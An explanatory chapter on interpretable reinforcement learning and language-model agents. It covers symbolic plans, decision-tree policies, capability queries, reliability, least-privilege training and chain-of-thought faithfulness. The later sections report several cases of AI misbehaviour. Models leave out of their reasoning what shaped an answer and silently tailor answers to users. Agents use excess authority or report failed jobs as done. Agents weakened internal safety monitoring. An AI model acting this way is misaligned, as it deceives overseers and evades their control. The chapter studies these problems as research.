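The researchers who interpreted the Sokoban network had to work out what each channel meant after training. Another approach is to choose the vocabulary beforehand. Someone lists statements that people understand, called symbols, such as "the robot is holding a cup", and writes a program that checks whether each is true at a given moment. Researchers have used these symbols to plan an agent's work, to write out a policy as rules, and to describe what a finished agent can do without looking inside it.

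### Plans made of named steps

*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) combines reinforcement learning with a planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In the main example, a simulated robot fetches coffee and mail in a small grid of offices. The user asks for a state in which "coffee delivered" and "mail delivered" are both true. A program turns this goal into a reward, so nobody has to write a new reward for each task.

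The planner uses a hand-written description of each action, which lists what must be true beforehand (the preconditions) and what changes afterwards (the effects). "Get coffee" has no preconditions, and afterwards the robot has coffee. "Deliver coffee" requires the robot to have coffee. Afterwards, the office has received the coffee, and the robot is at the office and no longer has coffee. The planner uses such descriptions to work out four steps: get the coffee, get the mail, deliver the coffee and deliver the mail.

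The descriptions leave out how to walk anywhere, so the robot learns to walk to each place by trial and error, with a reward for completing each step. Delivering coffee and delivering mail share one policy, because both require only walking to the office. The plan fixes the order of steps only where it matters. The robot must fetch each item before delivering it, but a separate policy learns whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first.

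Dividing the task makes rewards much more common. In the earlier example of 20 consecutive four-way choices, a random policy succeeded about once in a trillion attempts. If a plan divides that task into four steps of five choices, a random policy completes a given step about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. A robot that learns the steps one after another would then need thousands of attempts, rather than a trillion, to find its first rewards. The robot also uses each movement to update the policies for all the steps, including those it isn't carrying out, and the policies remain useful for later tasks.

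Illanes and colleagues trained the robot on four office tasks in turn, with 5 million training steps for each. On the last task, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Training steps needed | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with a symbolic plan | 70,000 | about 10 steps worse than the best possible |
| Skills without a plan | at least 1.8 million | comparable, later 5 steps worse than the best |
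| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.85 million | the best possible |

The 70,000 steps don't include the 15 million on the three earlier tasks, during which the robot practised fetching and delivering. The method without a plan had the same earlier training, while Q-learning started every task from nothing, so the method without a plan is the fairer comparison. Compared with that method, the plan made learning about 26 times as fast. The planned version never quite reached the best result, because a plan can rule out better ways of doing the task.

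A wrong description can cancel the benefit. In a second test, based on the game Minecraft, the robot had to collect materials and make tools. The action descriptions didn't mention that walking across a tool bench while carrying wood turned the wood into a plank, even if the robot needed the wood for something else. With this omission, the version that chose its own order of steps did no better than the method without a plan. It improved considerably when a program kept checking whether the rest of the plan would still work, but it didn't reach high-quality solutions.

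Plans of this kind make an agent's behaviour partly readable. The owner of a household robot could check the plan before the robot moved. If the gripper slipped and a glass broke, an investigator would know that it happened during the step "put the glass in the sink". But a learned policy produces the movements within each step, so the investigator still wouldn't know why the gripper slipped.

A person has to supply the statements, the program that checks them, the preconditions and effects, and the link between each planned action and a skill. This is easy for a grid of offices. In a kitchen, the program would have to decide from a camera image whether the table is clear, and it would probably be another neural network. Illanes and colleagues proved that the best policy of this kind always reaches the goal if a plan exists and every skill, once learned, always finishes and changes exactly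 what its description lists. A skill that sometimes knocks over a second glass while picking up the first doesn't meet this condition.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A whole policy can also consist of readable rules. In a decision tree, each question compares one input with a threshold, for example "Is the ball more than 3 centimetres to the left of the paddle?" The answers lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the action. Trees are difficult to train directly, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network first and then copied its behaviour into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

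1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, and keep its estimates of the values Q(s, a).
2. Play the game and record the states that come up. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in each later round.
3. Label each state with the action the network would choose, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to a weight w(s).
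5. Fit a tree to the sample and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The second and third steps come from DAgger, the procedure for correcting robots that learn from demonstrations. The main addition is the weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total the network expects from state s, and the minimum runs over the possible actions. The weight is therefore what the worst action would cost. Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is far away, and the network expects 1 point after its best move and 0.98 after its worst. The weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the two values might be 1 and −1, which gives a weight of 2. The second state then appears in the sample a hundred times as often, and the tree uses its limited number of questions where mistakes are expensive.

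On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while plain DAgger needed 7,967. Smaller trees may be possible, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### A proof that the tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues also made a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER copied the network into a tree of 31 nodes, and both played 50 test games perfectly. A player with a failure rate of up to 5.8% could still get that result, so the researchers tried to prove that the tree would never miss the ball.

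It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up, because the same reasoning then applies to every later bounce. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by more than 1 unit per step, so a return takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps. The tree divides the states into regions, and within each region the ball and paddle follow linear equations. The claim "the ball always comes back within 40 steps" therefore becomes a large set of linear inequalities. A program called a solver can search for a starting state that breaks the claim, and if none exists, the claim is true.

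The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined the tree, found a region where it chose a clearly bad action, and added a question at the top to correct this. The solver then found no more counterexamples, which proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail from the same starting position, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed from others.

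This is much more than anyone has achieved by reading the Sokoban network's channels. The proof covers every allowed starting state, and the researchers could rerun it after the repair, whereas each repair to KataGo required training a new attacker. Littlewood wanted this kind of proof for a simple backup system.

However, the proof depends on an exact model of how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they could only calculate, for five game states, how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. The same calculation for a network took a leading verification tool between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states, and had not finished for the fifth after an hour. A model of a kitchen would be far harder to write than a model of either game.

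### When a tree is too large to read

Harder tasks need larger trees, and eventually the tree performs worse than the network:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

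The half-cheetah tree loses only about 4% of the network's score, but it is hardly readable. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, so this one has 4,879 leaves, compared with 16 for the simplified Pong tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that although anyone can trace the rules behind a single action in a deep tree, people can't work through the computations themselves.

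There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable, and the limit depends on who is reading. An investigator who wants to know why the Atari tree made one move has to follow only about nine questions if the tree is well balanced, but a developer checking whether it ever does something dangerous has to consider all 385 leaves, and would do better to use a solver. A tree far too large to serve as an explanation can therefore still be useful for verification.

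In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural networks into several kinds of small programs. They measured readability without human judges, using proxies for how easily a person could work out a program's action. More readable programs didn't always perform worse, and no single kind of program gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

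The inputs must also mean something to people. The Atari tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed that a separate program had extracted from the screen. A tree that tested whether one pixel was brighter than another would be no easier to understand than a network. A household robot would need a network to find the cups and plates in its camera image, and an error there would give even readable rules the wrong input.

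Some recent methods use logical rules for part of the policy and a neural network for the rest. In *BlendRL* (2025), Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues combined the two in agents for Atari games. A rule can refer to objects and their relations, for example "if the oxygen is low, go up to the surface". The combined agents did better than purely neural or purely logical ones in the games tested. But the neural part remains opaque, so the rules can't fully explain what the agent does.

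A tree can also misrepresent the network it came from. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always next to the end wall, so moving toward either one takes the same moves. A tree copied from the network's play on those levels might therefore use the coin's position even though the network ignores it. The tree's rules are still an accurate explanation if the tree itself plays the game, but if the network plays, someone reading the tree could wrongly conclude that the agent is trying to reach the coin.

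### Asking a finished agent what it can do

An owner who buys a finished robot usually can't retrain it or see its network. Srivastava suggested that owners could query an agent in a simulator, and has developed ways to do this with several colleagues. The method in *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) requires a simulator, a list of the agent's instructions, and a set of statements that the user understands. Each query gives the agent a starting state and a sequence of instructions, and returns the number of instructions it completed and the state it ended in. A program uses these results to build a list of preconditions and effects like the one Illanes and colleagues had to write by hand.

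Take a delivery robot with the instruction "load the package onto the truck". The program wants to know how the statement "the package is at the depot" affects loading. The statement may have to be true beforehand, it may have to be false, or it may not matter. Two queries settle this:

| Starting state | Result | Possibility ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and package at the depot | The robot loads the package | The package has to be elsewhere |
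| Truck at the depot, package elsewhere | The robot can't load the package | The package's location doesn't matter |

The only remaining possibility is that loading requires the package to be at the depot. The end state of the first query also shows the effects of loading, since the package is in the truck and no longer at the depot. The user can now read that if the truck and the package are in the same place, loading moves the package into the truck.

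Testing every possible description would take far too long. Each statement can be true, false or irrelevant before an action, and can become true, become false or stay the same afterwards. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, which leaves seven. With five statements and two actions, there are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, possible descriptions. The program therefore considers one statement in one position at a time. Ruling out a possibility there rules out every complete description that contains it. A planner chooses a query by looking for a sequence of instructions for which two remaining possibilities predict different results.

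Verma and colleagues tested this on ten standard planning problems. The program used 17 queries for a robot gripper with three actions and 535 for the card game Freecell, which has ten. They also tried two simulators that show their states as images, using classifiers to translate the images into statements. The program found the correct description in both, after an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for a game with locked doors.

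These numbers are small compared with the 299 trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate for one task, because the method assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, so one run is enough to answer a query. A robot that drops one cup in a hundred would usually pass such a query, and the description would list carrying cups among its abilities.

The description is also limited to what the user's vocabulary can express and what the simulator can produce. If none of the statements distinguishes medicine from rubbish, no query will reveal that the robot throws medicine away. A CoinRun simulator that always puts the coin beside the wall would never show that the agent ignores the coin.

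### Finding the abilities worth describing

An agent's individual actions may be too detailed to tell a user much. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent presses keys, but a user wants to know whether it can defeat the monster. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, set the agent random tasks and translated the states it passed through into the user's vocabulary. Every change between the translated states became a candidate ability. Their program then had the agent try to get from one state to another by its own methods, and used the agent's successes and failures to complete the description of each ability. One result was that an agent next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

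The researchers tested whether such descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants and analysed the answers of 84. One group read descriptions of the keys, and the other read descriptions of six abilities that the program had discovered. Everyone then answered five questions. Each question showed a picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and participants chose the sequence that led from one to the other. The group that read about the abilities gave more correct answers and was significantly faster on all five questions.

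The study shows that descriptions at this level are easier to use than a list of keys, which isn't very surprising. The two groups also had different answers to choose from, and a single ability can replace many key presses. Comparing them with descriptions written by a person would have been a harder test. The agents in the experiments followed hand-written policies or used a search algorithm, so the results don't show how well the method works on trained networks, which may behave less consistently.

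### Chance and change

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the method to actions with several possible results. In its example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is in the same place as the item. The attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of draining the battery; otherwise nothing changes. The program first runs each query several times to find which results are possible, then estimates their probabilities from how often each occurred. It reached the accuracy at which an earlier method, GLIB, stopped improving, using at most 4% as many samples.

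The estimated probabilities are guaranteed to be correct only as the number of runs approaches infinity, which matters most for rare accidents. If the robot breaks one glass in a thousand, the chance of seeing no breakage in 299 attempts is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. The description would therefore probably omit the result the owner most needs to know. Readable descriptions don't replace the trials that the zero-failure bound requires.

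An agent may also change after the description is complete. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that used to collect rocks with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after a software update. The paper's program compares a few observations of the updated agent with the old description, marks the entries that may have changed, and sends queries only about those. When half the entries had changed, it needed 6.5 to 61 queries on average across six planning problems. Starting again with the original method took 15 to 316 queries to reach the same accuracy.

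Lost abilities are harder to detect than new ones, because a recording of what an agent does contains little evidence of what it can no longer do. The program looks for cases in which the agent takes more steps than it should need under the old description. This works only if the agent always chooses the shortest plan, and few learned policies reliably do. The program can also miss changes that do not appear in the observations, so its descriptions were often incomplete after large changes. It is a low-effort way to find out what to test again after a small update, but after a large one the owner would be safer building a new description from scratch.

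### Readable by design or well tested?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should not depend on opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She points out that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

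The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and many plausible medical theories have turned out to be wrong. London thinks careful testing is a better guide than an explanation, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate systems. He would restrict each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

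Rudin answers that people often assume a loss of accuracy without checking for one, particularly when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. She adds that a model can do well in tests for the wrong reason. One system for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. The simplified Pong example also supports her, since the tree played its test games perfectly but still had a fault that the solver could find.

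Those who agree with London can reply that a readable rule may be just as misleading. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care, but sending them home would have been dangerous. Doctors could spot the problem because the rule was readable, which supports Rudin's view. But they also needed to know why the rule held, and the model couldn't show that. A trial of whom to admit would have addressed the question directly.

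The two positions are closer than they look, because Rudin's proposal applies only where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one. A decision tree with three nodes meets that condition for balancing a pole. Nobody has produced such a model for a robot that folds laundry from camera images, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), by Rudin and colleagues, lists readable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges. A ban on opaque policies would therefore rule out most of today's learned robots.

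London's argument is hard to apply to taskable agents because it depends on testing a system for a specific use. Waymo can test its driving in a particular city, and its injury record is good evidence about its safety even though nobody can read its networks. But the maker of a household robot can't test instructions that nobody has thought of yet. It seems reasonable to accept an opaque policy for tasks the maker has tested thoroughly, and for all other tasks to put readable limits around it, such as a verified cap on speed and force.

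### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the operation of high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. European law doesn't require these systems to have readable policies. Deployers are people or organisations that use a system professionally, such as a care home with a robot, so a family using a robot at home doesn't count.

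The provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, its known limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must also describe human oversight arrangements and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should meet the general requirement. A list of preconditions and effects like those Verma and colleagues produce could help document what an agent can do, but it wouldn't replace measured accuracy.

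Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties apply to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 13 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation.

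## Language-model agents and the reasoning they write down

The most widely deployed taskable agents are language-model agents, which have no body. Each consists of a large language model and a program that connects it to tools, such as a web search, a database or a command line. The user writes an instruction, for example to move a hotel booking to the following week. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next command. The text so far is the agent's observation, the next piece of text is its action, and the model is its policy.

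Language-model agents normally attempt new tasks without any demonstrations, or with one or two examples in the instruction. A few robot models can now do something similar.

### Where the data went

The user needs almost no data because the developer has already trained the model on an enormous amount. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, about 110 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

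Few developers publish their training data, even when they release the finished network. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six of its models. The largest trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen text, including records of agents at work. Four smaller models trained on 22 trillion tokens each. Software generated about 10 trillion of the tokens the developers prepared, so the supply of training text no longer depends entirely on human writing.

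Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, which doesn't make it good at finishing a job that takes 30 commands, so developers add reinforcement learning in practice environments. Each environment is an isolated computer (a sandbox) with the files and tools for one task, and a program or a second language model scores the result. For the largest K2-Horizon model, its developers trained five specialist copies and merged them into one network. The office-work specialist trained on 5,600 tasks, the reasoning specialist on 7,500 and the instruction-following specialist on 15,000 prompts.

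Those are small numbers, but the model attempts each task many times. In office-work training, every update used 64 tasks with 32 attempts at each. If attempt i at a task earns the reward r_i, its weight in the update is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the average reward of the 32 attempts and s is their standard deviation. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive weight more likely, and those in attempts with a negative weight less likely. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing, and 8 of the 32 attempts succeed. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the group contains nothing to learn from, and the developers discard it.

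The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A policy trained from scratch might need a trillion attempts to earn its first reward, and pretraining eliminates most of those attempts. In *K2-Horizon*, the office-work specialist's single-attempt success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3% during training, while the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came from the model more reliably solving tasks it could already solve occasionally.

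Practice on this scale is possible because a sandbox costs far less than a robot. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek uses. One unit of about 160 servers provides about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 running at once. If every sandbox ran one test, the 3 million failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would take about a day, compared with nearly ten years at the AutoEval robot station. Running enough trials is therefore a much smaller obstacle for these agents than for robots. It is harder to find 3 million tasks that resemble what users will ask for, and to write programs that can tell whether the agent did each one correctly.

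### Success once and success every time

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the general formula for k attempts, which is the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k, and notes that real runs often deviate from it.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and attempts each one eight times, it will succeed every time on 43% of them. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds all eight times on 90% of tasks. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

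Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking, paying a refund or updating an insurance claim. A second language model plays the customer and gives some details only if the agent asks for them. Afterwards a program checks the company's database. The attempt fails if a required change is missing or if the agent has changed anything it shouldn't have. Each model attempted each task 20 times:

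| Model | Success in a single attempt | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 | Success rate on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on a single attempt, but Astra is more than two and a half times as likely to complete a task every time. Astra is closer to the agent that either can or can't do a task, while Kimi-K3's results depend much more on luck.

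Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. A company could not simply let it retry until it succeeded, because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's records. In about 10% of failures, averaged over the models, the agent's changes left the database in the wrong state, and sometimes the agent still reported that the job was done.

Also, a task in the third column could still fail about one time in seven, because the zero-failure bound for 20 successful trials is 13.9%.

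Success at one kind of task can be poor evidence of success at another. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69% of attempts at the retail tasks but 8% of attempts at the car insurance tasks. Newer models perform more evenly across tasks, but Claude Opus 5 still ranged from 81% for retail to 50% for bookings. The tasks are synthetic and the customers cooperative, so these rates may not match those at any real company.

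The same pattern appears in programming. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, many scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that an agent that always succeeds may still take different actions each time or run up very different costs. An auditor who approves how an agent paid one refund therefore can't assume it will pay the next one the same way.

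### Training agents to use only the authority they need

An agent may also do the job but use more access than the job requires. Asked to read a bug report and suggest a correction, it might edit the program itself. The principle of least privilege in security engineering is to give a process only the authority its current work needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small language model to follow this principle when using a command line and other software tools.

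A separate program examined every action before it ran and then examined its effects. It scored the action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task had a list z_req of the authority that was enough to complete it. With z for the highest scores the agent reached during the task, the excess is

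Δ = max(z − z_req, 0),

calculated separately for each of the six. Using less authority than the task allows earns nothing extra, so the agent has no reason to avoid a change that its user asked for. The reward added points mainly for completing the task. It took points away for excess authority and, most heavily, for attempts that the program had to block. The agent practised on 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

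Tu and Tu then tested it on 500 other tasks in 2,896 runs. "Safe success" means that the agent completed the task, gathered the evidence it needed, and used no excess authority. The safe success rate rose from 64.36% before training to 98.48% afterwards, and the share of runs that completed the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. About 30 of the 34 percentage points gained therefore came from completing more tasks, and fewer than four came from exceeding its authority less often.

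The 98.48% also comes from the best of three training runs, which used the same method but different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. On a smaller test of 206 tasks, the runs achieved safe success rates of 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu used this test to choose the second run and fully evaluated only that one. The other two runs failed to achieve safe success about six times as often, partly because they wrote malformed commands for some unfamiliar tools. All three runs greatly improved on the untrained model, but a developer who repeats the method is likely to get a result well below 98%.

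The chosen agent succeeded safely in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task that were absent from its training. Because these runs covered only 200 tasks, they are closer to 200 independent trials than to 1,020, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Some of the tools were new to the agent, but the sandbox and the scoring followed the same conventions as in training.

The restraint the agent had learned in familiar settings did not carry over to ToolPrivBench, an outside test of whether an agent turns to a more powerful tool than it needs, for instance after a weaker one fails temporarily. The untrained model did so in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%. After 400 more training tasks, half of them written in the style of that test, the figure fell to 38.05%. Adding an instruction to use as little authority as possible lowered it to 26.65%.

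### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

Language-model agents seem to offer a way around opacity that robot arms mostly lack. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act. An investigator can read why the agent chose a refund over a replacement, and a monitoring program can look for signs of trouble while the agent works.

This helps only if the text reflects what determined the action, a property called faithfulness. Later words depend partly on earlier ones, so the written reasoning has some effect on the action. But a network can also use information that doesn't appear in the text. If training rewards only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning includes everything that led to that answer.

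In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without help and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

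Similar experiments with the same DeepSeek model have produced very different figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the model described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's faithfulness evidently varies from one situation to the next.

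In all these experiments the hint is part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. During search training for the largest K2-Horizon model, tool output made up about 84% of the text in each run. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, examined what difference the source of the hint makes in 15 models that anyone can download.

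The researchers asked the model for help with questions that have two sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and let it find out which side the user favoured. This information came from the user's message or a tool, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer. This test is stricter than Chen, Benton and colleagues', because mentioning the preference is not enough.

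In all 15 models, the reasoning disclosed the tailoring less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less common in every model when the preference had to be inferred. For someone monitoring an agent, the important quantity is the share of all answers that follow the preference silently,

u = f(1 − d),

where f is the share that follow it and d is the share of those that disclose it. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, u is 20%. This share was 3 to 21 points higher when the information came from a tool.

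Some of the reasoning that doesn't mention the user's preference may still be faithful. With only two sides to choose from, a model that ignores the preference will sometimes agree with the user by chance, and its reasoning then has no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the same model took no firm position when it wasn't given the preference, but that doesn't prove the preference caused each answer. They also relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. A second judge reproduced the main findings but gave different absolute rates.

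Telling models to name the source of everything that shaped their answers narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between information from tools and information in messages in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common when the information was in the message, so an operator who looked only at the gap would have mistaken this for an improvement.

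Gema and colleagues also gave a monitoring model the agents' answers, with or without the reasoning, and asked it to detect tailoring. With the reasoning, the monitor scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning accounted for at most two percentage points of that. A weaker monitor benefited slightly more. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but in this test it added little to what the monitor could detect from the answer alone.

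Outsiders have less evidence about the commercial models that most people use. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some, but in different ways, and Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover them systematically.

### Tracing one answer through the network

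Researchers can check a model's written account against its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the network with a more readable substitute, whose features often correspond to recognisable ideas. They then graphed how these features influenced one another as the model produced a single answer, and tested the graph by suppressing or adding features, much as others did with the plans of the Sokoban network.

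In one clear example, a model gave an unfaithful explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. It had used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out the last digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

Tracing can thus reveal a mechanism that the written explanation leaves out, but it covers little of what a model does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only one answer to one prompt, and it leaves out part of the computation. Explaining the work of an agent that reads hundreds of pages and issues 50 commands would require a great many graphs, and they would not show how the agent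 will respond to a new instruction.

### Why opacity did not stop deployment

Companies released language-model agents when the agents' written reasoning was only partly faithful and their internal computation was mostly unexplained. Opacity therefore does not always prevent learned agents from being deployed.

This is partly because a programmer can run tests on an agent's code without knowing how the agent wrote it, and can restore the previous version if the tests fail. Many of the agent's mistakes take only a few minutes to fix, whereas a robot can't undo breaking a glass. The user also often sees the result before anything depends on it. These advantages shrink when an agent pays refunds or changes people's access to a bank's systems, because an error may harm someone before anyone notices.

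Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of its permission requests. Many of the requests were presumably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading them. Anthropic then introduced an automatic check that decides most requests. In a test on 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the check allowed 17%.

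Opacity becomes a bigger problem after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during coding work. It said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). Without an explanation, a developer can forbid the action and test for similar ones, but can't be sure which other situations would produce the same behaviour.

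For now, an operator can limit damage more by restricting what the agent can do than by reading its reasoning. A sandbox without access to the customer database protects that database even if the agent's written reasoning is inaccurate. The restriction also makes the agent less taskable, since it can no longer correct a customer's address. Tu and Tu recommend keeping such controls even for an agent trained to use little authority, because training makes overreach less frequent but cannot rule it out.
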